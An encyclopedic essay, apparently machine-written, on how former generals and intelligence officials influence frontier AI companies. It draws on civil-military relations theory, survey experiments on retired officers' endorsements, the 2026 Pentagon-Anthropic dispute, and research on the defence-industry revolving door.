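# Military and intelligence influence over civilian AI laboratories

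## Civilian control and why it matters for AI companies

Former generals, intelligence chiefs and defence officials now sit on the boards, advisory councils and staff of leading AI companies, most of them American. US security agencies also test some AI models before public release. Scholars of civil-military relations, the branch of political science that studies how societies govern their armed forces, have argued for nearly seventy years about what happens when soldiers and civilians share decisions. It is not obvious how much of that argument applies to private companies.

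In June 2024 Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had directed the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, joined the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He also joined the board committee that judges whether OpenAI's models are safe to release. He knew a great deal about how foreign states steal secrets, and an AI company has good reason to want that knowledge. The appointment might still matter to a scholar of civil-military relations, even though Nakasone had already left the army and no soldier had given OpenAI an order.

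OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are frontier laboratories, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A release committee at such a company has to consider alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend and of detecting when they do not. It also has to consider theft, misuse and the plans of rival states, and time spent on one of these concerns leaves less for the others. The NSA is part of the security state, which here means the armed forces, the defence department and the intelligence agencies, including their civilian leaders. "Flag officer" covers generals as well as admirals, serving or retired.

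Civilian control is the principle that elected civilians and their appointees, not soldiers, decide policy on the use of force and on the armed forces. The main threat to it in a young democracy is a coup, while the threat in an old one is quieter. *Agency Theory*, an essay on civil-military theory and its use in Africa, reproduces a passage in which the historian Richard Kohn tests civilian control in old democracies by whether civilians "frame the alternatives and define the discussion", as well as making the final choice. Kohn expects them to struggle when the military has great prestige and advanced bureaucratic skills. Of everything in this literature, Kohn's test applies best to a company board, because a director can lose every vote and still determine which dangers the committee spends its time on.

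### Huntington and Janowitz

Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) is still central to the education of American officers. Huntington asked how a country could keep its army both obedient and strong enough to defend it, and found two broad answers. Under subjective control, as Owens (2015) summarises it, civilians maximise their own power over the military by authority, influence or ideology, which makes the military less effective. Huntington preferred objective control, under which civilians decide when and why to use force, and officers plan and run the operations without civilian interference. In exchange, the officers stay out of politics altogether and remain what Huntington called "politically sterile and neutral".

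The bargain depends on a clear line between military and political matters, and Risa Brooks, in *Paradoxes of Professionalism* (2020), doubts that anyone can draw it. Her opening example is the 2009 review of US strategy in Afghanistan. General Stanley McChrystal pressed for a large counterinsurgency campaign with more troops, and accounts of the review suggest that military leaders underplayed the political obstacles to its success. A decade later McChrystal said that the war was the civilians' responsibility, and that he, as a "technician", had needed the troops to meet his operational objectives. He was following Huntington's rules and did not think of himself as doing politics, but his advice limited the president's options, at least as the public saw it.

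Huntington also held that officers share a distinctive "military mind", a conservative outlook that sets them apart from a liberal society, and predicted that the United States would have to adopt much of that outlook to survive the Cold War. The country survived without doing so, and the political scientist Peter Feaver points out that the same decades brought the civil rights movement, a larger welfare state and more court-protected individual rights. Feaver also found, according to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, that by many of Huntington's indicators civilians never adopted objective control, though the United States prevailed anyway. The theory has a poor record as prediction but survives as a professional norm. That norm is relevant to Nakasone's committee seat because he was trained as an officer to keep out of civilian decisions and, on retirement, joined a body that makes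 them.

Morris Janowitz, a sociologist often contrasted with Huntington, thought the separation between military and civilian spheres was already failing. His *Sociology and the Military Establishment* (1959) traced the failure to technology. New weapons need civilian technicians to build and maintain them, which weakens the boundary between the military and civilian life. A permanent threat of war keeps the armed forces permanently large. Politicians need officers to explain what new weapons mean for strategy, and the officers' knowledge and "heightened prestige" give them a role in areas that had belonged to civilians. *Military Mission* (1960), an extract published in Air & Space Forces Magazine, adds an observation that could also describe the AI industry now, that the armed forces had begun to create their own requirements for new technology, and those requirements in turn influenced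 how industry organised itself.

Later writers call this convergence theory. Janowitz did not treat convergence as a disaster. Unlike Huntington, who relied on distance between the military and society, he looked to closer ties so that officers would absorb civilian values and become what he called a constabulary force. The Trebuchet's *Panel Remarks* quote his description of this force as "committed to the minimum use of force". He thought convergence had a limit because soldiers must be ready to fight, so the officer's ideal remains the strategic commander and never quite becomes the engineer.

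On this view, a retired general at an AI company is an ordinary and perhaps healthy product of a technological age. But Janowitz was mostly describing civilian habits moving into the army, and the ties that spread those habits can also lead a company's directors to think like officers. If he was right that preparation for combat shapes the whole military organisation, its former leaders will bring some of that outlook with them.

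### Feaver's principal-agent model

Both theories rest on the good character of officers, who obey either because they are professionals or because they share society's values. *Agency Theory* notes that Huntington's argument is nearly circular, since he explains obedience by professionalism and then defines professionalism partly as obedience. Feaver, in *Armed Servants* (2003), starts instead from the calculations of the people involved. He borrows the principal-agent model from economics, in which a principal (such as an employer) gives work to an agent (such as an employee) whose interests differ and whose conduct is hard to observe. In his version, civilians are the principal and the military is the agent. He calls it "working" when the military does what civilians want and "shirking" when it does not.

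A general can shirk in this sense while working hard, if the work is for a policy the president has rejected. A general also shirks by exaggerating the cost of a mission to avoid it. This form is the hardest to catch because the civilian depends on the general for the estimate. *Agency Theory* compares this dependence to relying on a mechanic to say which repairs a car needs.

An agent will shirk when the gain is larger than the penalty multiplied by the chance of suffering it. Most principal-agent models assume that a principal who catches a shirker will punish him. Feaver drops that assumption, because civilians often hesitate to punish a popular officer. The condition for shirking, in simplified form, is then

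gain > (chance of being caught) × (chance of punishment if caught) × penalty.

Some invented numbers show what each part does.

| Situation | Gain | Chance caught | Chance punished if caught | Penalty | Expected penalty | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close monitoring | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 30 | 15 | works |
| Loose monitoring | 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 30 | 6 | shirks |
| Close monitoring, prestigious agent | 10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 30 | 6 | shirks |
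| Loose monitoring, similar preferences | 4 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 30 | 6 | works |

Monitoring also takes the principal's time and creates friction. If moving from loose to close monitoring would burden civilians by 8 units, and the shirking would harm them by only 5, they will sensibly tolerate the shirking. The methods Feaver lists run from mild to intrusive: careful selection of senior officers, reliance on "fire alarms" (outsiders such as journalists and think tanks who notice and report misconduct), regular audits and hearings, and finally taking the task away. Punishments include budget cuts, forced retirement and court martial.

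The third row of the table has well-known historical counterparts. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) chose two cases in which they see little doubt that a general was insubordinate: Douglas MacArthur's conduct under President Truman during the Korean War, and Colin Powell's defeat of President Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. Truman dismissed MacArthur, but Powell finished his term.

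Feaver's model also includes the moral claim that in a democracy "civilians have the right to be wrong". A general who quietly defeats a foolish policy has made a decision that belonged to civilians, even if the country is safer as a result.

### Where the theories fit badly

All three theories are about a state controlling its own army. A frontier laboratory is a private firm whose directors were not elected, so voters do not lose a power they held when a retired general gains influence over its release decisions. The right to be wrong does not extend to a chief executive either, because civilians hold that right by answering to voters. Describing the general's appointment as a breach of civilian control applies the term to something it does not cover.

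It is also hard to identify the principal whom a director with a military or intelligence background serves. Legally, he owes duties to the company, or to the mission in its charter if it has one, and none to the army. In practice, a former intelligence chief may keep old friendships, a security clearance and some hope of another government post, each of which keeps him attentive to his former service. He may also have kept the officer's ethic of subordination to the elected government, which is a virtue in uniform but might make him slower than other board members to refuse a government request that the company ought to refuse. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and he could just as easily transfer a strong sense of duty to his new employer.

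A director can be scrupulously loyal to the company and still bring a military or intelligence outlook to its decisions. Someone who has spent thirty years watching hostile states will tend to see AI as a contest with them. If he argues for tighter security and a faster release because a rival is close behind, he is giving the board his honest judgement, so audits will not reveal any misconduct. What Feaver calls adverse selection, the problem of choosing the right agent in the first place, is therefore the more useful half of his model for AI companies. The influence begins at the appointment, when the board decides whose experience it lacks, and it grows if people with the same kind of experience fill several seats.

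Military and intelligence influence over AI laboratories can also affect civilian control, though less directly. Fire alarms depend on outsiders who are independent of the agency they watch. A laboratory that sells models to an intelligence agency can learn things about how the agency uses them that few journalists or legislators will see, and it could object, or at least refuse to take part. If its directors and senior staff come from that agency, it may be a less reliable alarm. This extends Feaver's argument to a case he did not discuss, and it is the strongest reason for people who care about democratic control of the armed forces, and not only about AI, to watch who sits on these boards.

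Arrangements for civilian control can also go out of date. *Civilian Control and the Constitution* (Huntington, 1956) argues that the framers of the US Constitution provided for civilian control in the only form they knew, and that the same provisions obstructed it in the twentieth century. The framers did not provide for private companies holding technology that the armed forces want and cannot easily make themselves.

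### Serving officers, retired officers and civilian leaders

Talk of "military influence" on AI companies usually runs together people in quite different positions.

Serving officers act under orders. If an officer at the NSA asks a laboratory to change an AI model, the chain of command above that officer, up to the civilian defence secretary and the president, is answerable for the request. Feaver's model applies almost unchanged, including the risk that the officer is pursuing something the service wants but no civilian has approved.

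Retired officers can take whatever civilian work they like, but the law does not treat them wholly as civilians. *Speaking Out* (Brooks, Robinson and Urben, 2023) lists what still binds them: the military justice code, at least in theory, some loosely enforced rules on political activity, and a cooling-off period of one to two years during which retired flag officers may not lobby their former service. Otherwise, their conduct is governed mainly by norms. These rules cover speech, campaigning and lobbying, not how a retired general should vote on the release of an AI model. Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the most senior US officer), nonetheless called himself "a general for life" in remarks that *Generals and Political Interventions in American History* (Joyner, 2016) reports with approval. Much of the public seems to share his view, since *The Military and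 the Election* (Lee, 2024) reports that Americans largely cannot tell retired generals from serving ones. A company that appoints a retired general may therefore appear to have the military's blessing, even though it has hired only an individual.

The civilian political leaders of security agencies are neither military nor intelligence officers. Civilian control operates through the defence secretary. *To Support and Defend* (2022), an open letter in War on the Rocks signed by eight former secretaries and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs, describes the chain of command for operational orders as running from the president to the civilian secretary to the commanders in the field. The office matters more than the background of the person who holds it. James Mattis, who signed the letter, was a retired Marine general when he became secretary in 2017, and Congress had to waive a law that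 keeps recently retired officers out of the post.

Axios reported in *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense, pressed four leading AI laboratories in early 2026 to let the military use their tools for "all lawful purposes". The demand was consistent with civilian control of the military because the department is under civilian command. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth himself later announced that it would drop Anthropic's products. Wildeford, in *The Pentagon's War on Anthropic*, finds the principle behind the demand "entirely defensible". He argues that Raytheon does not tell the Pentagon which targets to hit with its missiles, and that private firms would be setting military policy if every contractor could veto particular uses.

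That argument correctly establishes that a company should not command the army, but it does not give the defence secretary authority over a company, which is outside the chain of command and can ordinarily refuse to sell. The former secretaries' letter also describes civilian control as shared among all three branches of government, so a secretary's wish alone is not a decision by the elected government as a whole. An expert comment from the University of Oxford in March 2026 attributed the dispute to governance gaps that predate the present administration. It said companies had tried to set limits through their own usage policies because there were no clear institutional frameworks. A defence secretary who pushes against those policies is exercising civilian control over the Pentagon while also putting security-state pressure on a private laboratory.

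## What endorsements by retired officers do to voters and to the military

A company that appoints a retired general gets that person's knowledge and may also get some of the trust Americans place in their armed forces, although the armed forces had no say in the appointment. This borrowed prestige is the least formal way the military can affect an AI company. Political scientists have measured it, but almost always in presidential elections.

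The modern practice began in 1988, when P.X. Kelley, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, endorsed George H.W. Bush in a primary. In 1992 William Crowe, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and about 21 other retired generals and admirals endorsed Bill Clinton, which helped him against the charge that he had dodged the Vietnam draft. The lists then grew. *Not Putting Their Money Where Their Mouth Is* (Griffiths and Simon, 2021) counts 501 endorsements for Mitt Romney in 2012 and 5 for Barack Obama. More than 200 retired flag officers endorsed Donald Trump in 2024, according to *More Than 200 Retired Admirals and Generals Endorse Trump* (2024), a report in The Federalist, a partisan outlet that welcomed their letter.

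These lists strain the norm of nonpartisanship, under which members of the armed forces serve whichever party wins and stay out of public campaigning. The norm has long applied to retired officers too. *Politicization of the Military* (Urben, 2025) quotes General Omar Bradley's advice that a retired general should "mothball his opinions". Politicians want generals' names because the public trusts the military, but using the names for politics puts that trust at risk. The scholar Jason Dempsey calls this "the paradox of prestige". The same warning appears in the subtitle of *Military Prestige During a Political Crisis: Use It and You'll Lose It* (Golby and Feaver, 2020).

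### Effects on votes

Feaver, who devised the principal-agent model of civilian control, helped run the first published experiment on whether endorsements win votes. In *Military Campaigns*, Golby, Dropp and Feaver (2012) surveyed 2,517 registered voters during the 2012 presidential race and randomly assigned them to three groups. A control group of 837 was asked only how they would vote. Another 841 first read that, according to recent reports, "most members of the military and veterans" supported Obama. The remaining 839 read the same about Romney. The prompt named no general because the researchers assumed that, apart from a few celebrities such as Colin Powell, endorsers influence voters by giving the impression that the military as a whole approves of the candidate.

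| Support for Obama | No prompt | Told military backs Obama | Told military backs Romney |
|---|---|---|---|
| All voters | 45% | 48% | 48% |
| Democrats | 90% | 87% | 90% |
| Republicans | 3% | 4% | 6% |
| Independents | 32% | 41% | 36% |

Among all voters, Obama gained three points whether they heard that the military preferred him or Romney, and the gain was not statistically significant. People who identified with a party hardly changed their preferences. Independents who heard that the military backed Obama were nine points more likely to support him, and the difference reached 14 points among those who paid little attention to foreign policy news. Romney got no similar benefit. But when Golby and colleagues included independents who said they leaned towards one candidate, Obama's gain shrank to four points and was no longer statistically significant. The endorsement seems to have worked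 mainly on people who were undecided and knew little about foreign policy.

The researchers attribute the difference between the candidates to surprise. Voters already expect soldiers to prefer Republicans, so they learn something new when the military supports a Democrat. Veterans reacted differently. They favoured Romney by 50% to 38% in the control group and by 57% to 29% among those told that the military backed Obama. This shift may be due to chance, since only 168 veterans saw that prompt, or the veterans may have known the claim was doubtful and resented it.

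In October 2020 Golby and Feaver repeated the experiment and described it in Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for the public. A control group of about 850 people again answered a plain question. Four other groups of similar size read that either Joe Biden or Trump had the support of most members of the military, or of "most retired admirals and generals". There was again little overall effect, except among independents, whose support for Biden was nearly 10 points higher when they read that the military backed him. The results were about the same whether the prompt mentioned the military in general or retired officers.

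Independents were about 12% of the sample, or roughly a hundred people in a group of 850, so a ten-point swing is about ten people. Neither survey would prove much alone. Similar results eight years apart make the effect more believable, but it is still a small effect on a small part of the electorate.

### Effects on opinion about war

Officers have more influence when the question is a military one. In the summer of 2012, the same three researchers asked 5,500 American adults about possible interventions abroad, telling some of them what senior military leaders thought. Military opposition cut public support for using force by 7 percentage points, while military approval raised it by 3, according to *Public Endorsements by Senior Military Influence American Attitudes* (2013), a summary from CNAS, the think tank that published the study. Republicans responded most.

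Golby, Feaver and Dropp (2018), in *Elite Military Cues and Public Opinion About the Use of Military Force*, found the same imbalance across a series of experiments with nearly 12,000 completed interviews. They also found that officers' approval changed people's minds mainly by making a mission seem more legitimate, so that people were more inclined to think it was the proper thing to do. The belief that generals know which operations are likely to succeed played a smaller part.

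An officer may influence voters without expressing an opinion. In *Aiming at Doves*, an experiment published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, participants saw pictures of the US president in front of soldiers, students, children or ordinary people. Only the pictures with soldiers had a significant effect. They moved participants towards spending on defence over education by making threats to national security seem greater.

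### The cost to the military

The 2012 experiment gave little support to critics of endorsements. About 77% of respondents had high confidence in the military whether or not they had read that it backed a candidate. But the share who thought that most members of the military were violent, homophobic or racist was 3 to 5 points higher among people who had read about an endorsement, with no matching change for good qualities such as selflessness. These people were also somewhat more willing to let the military speak out on politics (64% against 60%), so reading about endorsements may have weakened the public's own support for the norm against doing so.

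A later experiment by Golby and Feaver found much greater damage to the military's reputation. They gave some respondents information showing the military acting in line with one party. Democrats who learned that it was siding with Republicans rated its competence, ethical standards and honesty 10 to 16 points lower than a control group did, and were 12 points less likely to think that it shared their values. Republicans who learned that it was siding with Democrats rated it 11 to 15 points lower. People who learned that the military favoured their own party mostly kept their good opinion of it or thought slightly better of it.

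That experiment was about the military's own behaviour, so its results apply to a letter from retired officers only if the public fails to distinguish them from the serving military. The public largely does fail to make that distinction. In surveys that the research organisation NORC ran for Golby and Feaver in 2019 and 2020, about 60% of respondents thought that retired officers' views closely or somewhat closely reflected those of people on active duty. Civilians who followed military news closely were even more likely to think so, at almost 80%. Few respondents were reacting to a particular officer, since more than 80% could not recognise Mark Milley, then or soon to be the most senior officer in the country, or several other flag officers often in the news.

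Good Authority's *Three things to know about military endorsements for the 2020 campaign* (2020) describes a 2018 experiment by Michael Robinson, in which people thought less of retired officers who endorsed candidates or turned to partisan commentary. They also trusted the military less when the officer was on the other side politically.

Zachary Griffiths, an army officer who has studied endorsers' motives, argues that critics overstate the harm because the evidence does not show significant damage to civil-military relations. Lee contrasts his article with the other research. Griffiths notes that endorsements in presidential elections rose from 1 in 1988 to 180 in 2016, with a peak of 506 in 2012, while Gallup recorded a 15% rise in public confidence in the military. In 2019 the Senate was still confirming generals by voice vote, which suggests that politicians had not lost trust in them.

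The rise in confidence is weaker evidence than Griffiths needs. Candidates seek generals' endorsements because the public trusts generals, as *Speaking Out* observes, so growing trust would produce more endorsements even if each one did a little harm. Urben also argues that endorsements might do harm because endorsers trade on a rank they keep for life while claiming to stand above politics, and never face the scrutiny that a retired general gets when he runs for office. Griffiths himself warned in Defense One's *Let's Use Peer Pressure to End Political Endorsements by Retired Generals* (2020) that endorsements were eroding politicians' trust in military advice and might weaken nonpartisanship among the troops. He wanted 1,000 retired flag officers to sign a letter against the practice, but five years later, Urben notes, nobody had organised one.

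More recent polling does not settle the argument. Gallup found high confidence in the military among 72% of Americans in 2020 and 61% in 2024. In *Should Retired Generals and Admirals Be Organizing into Partisan Groups to Influence the Election?* (2024), the retired general Charles Dunlap attributes this decline partly to retired officers' partisan activity. But Trump was publicly attacking senior officers in the same period, and a national average cannot separate the two influences. Confidence also depends heavily on who is president. In the 2025 poll, seven months into Trump's second term, it had risen by 18 points among Republicans and fallen by 21 among Democrats.

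Lee concludes that the risk of politicisation is real but that the findings are not definitive, which seems right. The experiments are good evidence that people trust the military less when they see it take the side they oppose. They do not show how much a single letter reduces trust, and a letter that few people read probably reduces it very little.

### Why retired officers lend their names

Griffiths and Simon matched 1,340 endorsements, made by 1,041 retired flag officers between 2004 and 2016, with records of campaign contributions. An endorsement is visible and requires almost nothing of the officer, while a donation costs money and few people notice it, so comparing the two helps to distinguish committed supporters from officers who endorsed as a favor. They concluded that about 10 of the endorsers hoped to improve their material situation, 193 wanted to advance their political beliefs,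 and the rest were showing solidarity with peers or acquaintances.

In his Defense One article, Griffiths writes that this last group, 81% of endorsers, acted after a nudge from their peers. The figure is less certain than it looks, because nobody observed the nudges and the 81% is roughly what remains of the 1,041 after subtracting the other two groups. The explanation is still plausible, since all eight officers Griffiths interviewed said that a friend had asked them to endorse and then to ask others.

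For *Speaking Out*, Brooks, Robinson and Urben sent a survey to 39 retired flag officers in the winter of 2020–21 and received 23 complete answers. Of these respondents, 69% said that peers had urged them to endorse a candidate, but as a group they ranked peer pressure as the least important influence on whether they spoke out. They gave more weight to the Constitution, democratic institutions and their own moral convictions. The researchers suspect that some gave the more flattering answer, which is a reasonable suspicion in a profession built on hierarchy.

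The same survey found that 32% had endorsed a candidate and 71% were uncomfortable with doing so. Most accepted that there is a norm against partisan activity, but they disagreed about its limits and about when an emergency justifies breaking it. Brooks and her colleagues call the norm "contested", somewhere between robust and dead. The survey had only 23 respondents, 18 of them from the army and many from the researchers' own networks, so the percentages can't be generalised to the country's 7,500 or so retired flag officers. The respondents also answered while Trump was disputing an election result, which may have affected their answers. Larger surveys suggest that serving army officers have moved towards restraint. In 2009, 68% thought it proper for retired generals to express political views publicly, but only 49% did in surveys between 2017 and 2020.

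The near absence of financial motives among endorsers probably does not extend to officers who join companies, because directors, unlike endorsers, are normally paid. Friends might still influence who joins. If one retired general can bring another to a campaign by asking, he can do the same for a company looking for directors or advisers.

### From candidates to AI companies

No experiment found so far tests what people think when a retired general endorses an AI company or joins its board. Researchers could run one without much difficulty. They could tell one group that a company had appointed a retired general, tell another that it had appointed a civilian with the same experience in computer security, and ask both groups and a control group how much they trusted the company and the military. Until someone does this, the argument has to rely on analogy.

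Rank lends credibility, at least on military subjects. A former NSA director who warns that foreign spies want to steal an AI model is addressing a question close to those on which officers move opinion. His career gives him no special authority on whether the model will reliably do what its developers intend. The public may not distinguish between the two subjects, since officers' approval of a war moved opinion mainly by making the war seem legitimate, and the soldiers in *Aiming at Doves* expressed no view at all.

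The closest parallel is an experiment on recruiting election staff. Espinoza (2025), in *Inspiring Confidence and Easing Insecurity in the Pre-election period*, tested announcements about recruiting people to work in the 2024 US elections. Participants who read that officials were recruiting veterans expected less fraud and had fewer concerns about voters' safety. A civilian body therefore gained trust by recruiting people with military backgrounds for civilian work. However, the announcements concerned veterans as a group rather than retired generals, and the employer was not a company selling a product.

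If prestige works best on people without settled opinions, an AI company might gain more from it than a presidential candidate does. Most voters have a party, but far fewer are likely to have a firm view on whether one laboratory tests its models more carefully than another. In the experiments on war, however, military opposition moved opinion more than twice as far as military support, so a general who left a company's board and criticised it in public could harm it more than his appointment had helped it.

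The strongest evidence concerns whether the public thinks a retired officer speaks for the military. Most people do to some degree, and since they rarely know the officer's name, they must be responding to the title. The law adds to the confusion because it does not treat retired officers wholly as civilians. Dunlap points out that a retired officer who wanted to be fully civilian could resign his commission, giving up his pension and title, but says he has never seen a retired general do it. People may regard a board seat as an ordinary job, and so infer less from it about the military's opinion than they would from a campaign letter. NORC asked about officers' views and not their employers, so its survey does not settle this.

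Legislators, government buyers and large corporate customers may matter more to a laboratory than the general public does. They know more about who these officers are, and nobody has run comparable experiments on them. A general's contacts may matter more to them than his title. Richard Danzig, who organised Obama's outreach to retired officers in 2008, told Golby and colleagues that the outreach had brought the campaign new advice and relationships as well as electoral benefits.

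It is less clear who would lose public trust when a retired officer joins an AI company. In an election, the military loses trust among supporters of the other party. An AI company has no opposing party, so an appointment might not reduce trust in the military until the company became involved in a scandal or a political fight. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 was such a fight, and the public did not simply side with the military. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US military uses tools* (2026) reported that 44% of Americans thought AI companies should be able to restrict military use of their tools, while 25% thought the military should be able to use them as it wished. In a poll of 1,976 adults published by ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, 53% would let companies rule out uses such as domestic surveillance or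 autonomous weapons, and 29% would require them to give the military full access. People can hold these opinions and still admire generals, but a company that advertises its military connections could lose some of the public's trust.

Former officials can also use their prestige to support a laboratory against the Pentagon. The advocacy group ARI's *New poll: three quarters of Americans support limits on AI surveillance* (2026) mentions a letter to Congress from a bipartisan group of former defence and intelligence officials, including an ARI executive. They asked for an investigation of the Pentagon's decision to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which shuts a company's products out of covered government work. Some of them had served in the department they were opposing.

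Rival companies may all end up borrowing the military's reputation. Danzig compared endorsements to armaments, because once one campaign has them, the other takes a risk by going without. Golby and colleagues suspected that competing endorsements would largely cancel out. If every frontier laboratory appointed a retired general, none would stand out for having one, but the military's reputation would be tied to the conduct of them all.

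## Retired officers on the boards of defence companies

Arms manufacturers have hired retired generals for far longer than AI companies have, so there is a better record of what a company gets in return. Americans call this the revolving door, in which people move from government posts to companies that sell to the government or are regulated by it, and sometimes back again. Most researchers who study it have examined whether former officials help companies influence the Pentagon. Far fewer have examined whether former officials bring the Pentagon's priorities into the company, which is the more pressing question for an AI company.

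### How common the practice is

The most careful count comes from *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress. GAO matched the records of everyone who left the Pentagon between 2014 and 2019 with tax data and with staff records from 14 large contractors. In 2019 those companies employed 1,718 people who had been senior Pentagon officials or had managed its purchases as acquisition officials. Some 94% came from the acquisition staff, and only 75 were former generals or admirals. More than 100,000 people in these categories had left the Pentagon in the period, so the 14 companies employed fewer than 2% of them.

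The rate is much higher among the most senior officers. *March of the Four-Stars* (Hartung and Fisher 2023), a brief for the Quincy Institute, a think tank critical of military spending, followed the 32 four-star officers who retired between June 2018 and July 2023. At least 26 of them went to work for the arms industry. The brief also covers many more kinds of employer than GAO did, including consultancies, lobbying firms and investment funds. Fifteen of the officers became directors of, or advisers to, small and medium-sized contractors, and only five or six (the brief gives both figures) took senior positions at one of the ten largest. The count of 26 is probably low, because the 32 officers include a commandant of the Marine Corps who retired in the last month of the period and had taken no such job.

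Critics of the industry often cite a third set of figures, from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. POGO's *Brass Parachutes*, published in 2018, reports 645 instances of the 20 largest contractors using former officials as lobbyists, directors or executives, nearly 90% of them as lobbyists. The total counts a lobbyist with four contractors as clients four times, and it includes former members of Congress and their staff. POGO also keeps a database of Pentagon officials and officers who joined a contractor within two years of leaving. It held at least 380 names, going back to 2008, including 100 three-star or four-star officers. POGO does not say how many such officers retired in those years, so nobody can calculate from its figures what share joined a contractor.

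| Count | Who | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Senior and acquisition officials who left the Pentagon in 2014–2019 | 14 large contractors | 1,718, including 75 flag officers |
| POGO, instances | Former officials, officers, members of Congress and senior congressional staff | 20 largest contractors | 645 |
| POGO, people | Senior Pentagon officials and officers who left from 2008 on | Contractors with at least $10 million a year in Pentagon contracts | At least 380 |
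| Hartung and Fisher | Four-star officers who retired between June 2018 and July 2023 | Arms companies of any size, their consultants, lobbyists and investors | At least 26 of 32 |

It is hard to tell whether the practice is growing, because an earlier GAO report, which found 2,435 former officials at 52 contractors in 2006, covered a different set of companies. The number rose at some companies that appear in both reports, such as Lockheed Martin (from 221 to 253) and General Dynamics (from 207 to 287). Contractors' own figures are unreliable, since ten of them told GAO that they employed 816 former officials in 2019 and the auditors found 1,149.

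Newer counts cover people other than retired officers. Mecklin's *The defense revolving-door, Silicon Valley edition* (2026) traces links between the two armed services committees in Congress and more than 100 contractors, consultants and lobbyists. According to Responsible Statecraft, the Quincy Institute's online magazine, the report names 21 former lawmakers and 10 former senior staff who moved into such jobs in the past decade. There are similar concerns in Britain. Prospect's *The defence industry's revolving door* (2026) describes a political adviser who left the Ministry of Defence in August 2023 and joined Helsing, a German defence firm, that November. By February the adviser had returned to the ministry for a meeting alongside Helsing, though there is no evidence that anyone broke a rule.

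### What a company gains

A company that appoints a retired officer may want access to the officer's former colleagues. POGO calls the revolving door the quickest way for a company to get a phone call answered inside the Pentagon. The company may instead want to know what its buyer is looking for. Rear Admiral James Murdoch ran the Navy's programme for the littoral combat ship, a small and troubled warship, from 2011 to 2014. He then took a business development job at Lockheed Martin, one of the ship's main builders. Hartung and Fisher list him among the former Navy men who helped stop the Navy from retiring several of the ships early. As is usual, his career gave him both contacts and knowledge, so it is hard to say which his employer was paying for.

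A retired officer on the board can also make a company seem worth dealing with. Before he became defence secretary, James Mattis joined the board of Theranos, a company that claimed to have invented a better blood test. The test did not work, and prosecutors charged the company's founder with fraud in 2018. Mattis, who received $150,000 a year, later said that nobody had told him about the limits of the devices while he was a director. Like Mattis, outsiders could not judge the technology themselves, which made his name valuable to Theranos.

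The most worrying possibility is that a company gives an officer a board seat in return for favours done while still serving. While he was head of US Central Command, Mattis had also pressed the Army to buy the Theranos equipment. In 2010 General James Cartwright blocked the Army from cancelling a surveillance balloon made by Raytheon, and he joined Raytheon's board after he retired. Neither case proves that there was a deal, since both men may have believed in the products. The clearest proven case involves a civilian, Darleen Druyun, who managed weapons purchases for the Air Force. She helped Boeing win billions of dollars of business while negotiating jobs there for her son-in-law and herself. In 2004 she pleaded guilty to conspiracy, and a judge sentenced her to nine months in prison. The Congressional Budget Office found that taxpayers would have overpaid by nearly $5.7 billion on one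 aircraft deal she was negotiating.

Few officials are as reckless as Druyun, and an officer may do a contractor a favour just by keeping quiet. According to a 1983 internal Air Force memo quoted by POGO, if a colonel or general makes a fuss over high costs and poor quality, "no nice man will come to see him when he retires". In Feaver's principal-agent model, the prospect of a future salary gives an officer more to gain from shirking, and civilians have little chance of catching one who shirks by not complaining.

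These explanations predict different things, so in principle researchers could tell them apart.

| Why the company benefits | What the evidence should look like |
|---|---|
| Access to former colleagues | Contracts rise mainly with the officer's old service, then fall back as the colleagues there retire |
| Knowledge of what buyers want | Bids improve even when evaluators do not know who prepared them, and the benefit outlasts the colleagues |
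| Certification | Investors and civilian customers respond once the company announces the appointment, most strongly if few people had heard of the company |
| Favours done in office | The company does unusually well with the officer's department before he retires |

### What researchers have measured

The best evidence on access is a 2010 London School of Economics study, cited by POGO, of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. Their revenue fell by 24%, or about $177,000, when that senator left office. A lobbyist still knows as much about the Senate the day after the senator leaves, so the drop is a reasonable estimate of what clients were paying for that one relationship. The rest of their revenue could reflect skill, inside knowledge or other contacts. Lobbyists sell introductions for a living, though, so the share may be quite different for a director who attends a few board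 meetings a year.

*The Value of the Revolving Door* (Luechinger and Moser, 2014) is an event study of Senate-confirmed Pentagon appointees under six administrations. It compares companies' share prices around an announcement with the prices that movements in the wider market would predict. Shares rose more than predicted when someone from a company received a Pentagon post, and also when a company appointed a former official. Close competitors saw no such gain, so good news for the whole industry is an unlikely explanation.

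Share price gains when executives are appointed to the Pentagon are more revealing than gains when former officials join companies. An executive who leaves for government takes his knowledge out of the company, so investors must expect it to benefit in some other way, perhaps from having a sympathetic official or a buyer who understands its products. They may also see the appointment as a sign that the administration already favours the company's kind of weapon. A rise in the shares when a former official joins a company could have many explanations, including the hope that he will manage it well. In both cases, share prices reflect investors' expectations, which may be wrong about how much a retired officer or other appointee will benefit the company.

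Neither study tracks contract awards. A good test would look at companies that appointed, for example, a retired Army general, and compare their Army awards with their Navy and Air Force awards before and after the appointment. Even then, the appointment might not have caused a rise in Army awards, because a company that expects to win more of them has a reason to recruit someone who knows the Army.

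*Military CEOs* (Benmelech and Frydman, 2015) comes closer to the question that matters for an AI company, whether military experience changes what companies do. It compares large American companies whose chief executives had served in the armed forces with those whose chief executives had not. The veterans invested less, and their companies were less often involved in fraud and did better when their industry was in a downturn. Military service may not have caused these differences, because people who join the military may differ from others to begin with, and boards that already want caution may choose a cautious veteran. Benmelech and Frydman tried to address the first problem by using differences between generations, since men born in some years were far more likely to serve. That helps, but growing up in the Depression might also make a man reluctant to borrow and spend.

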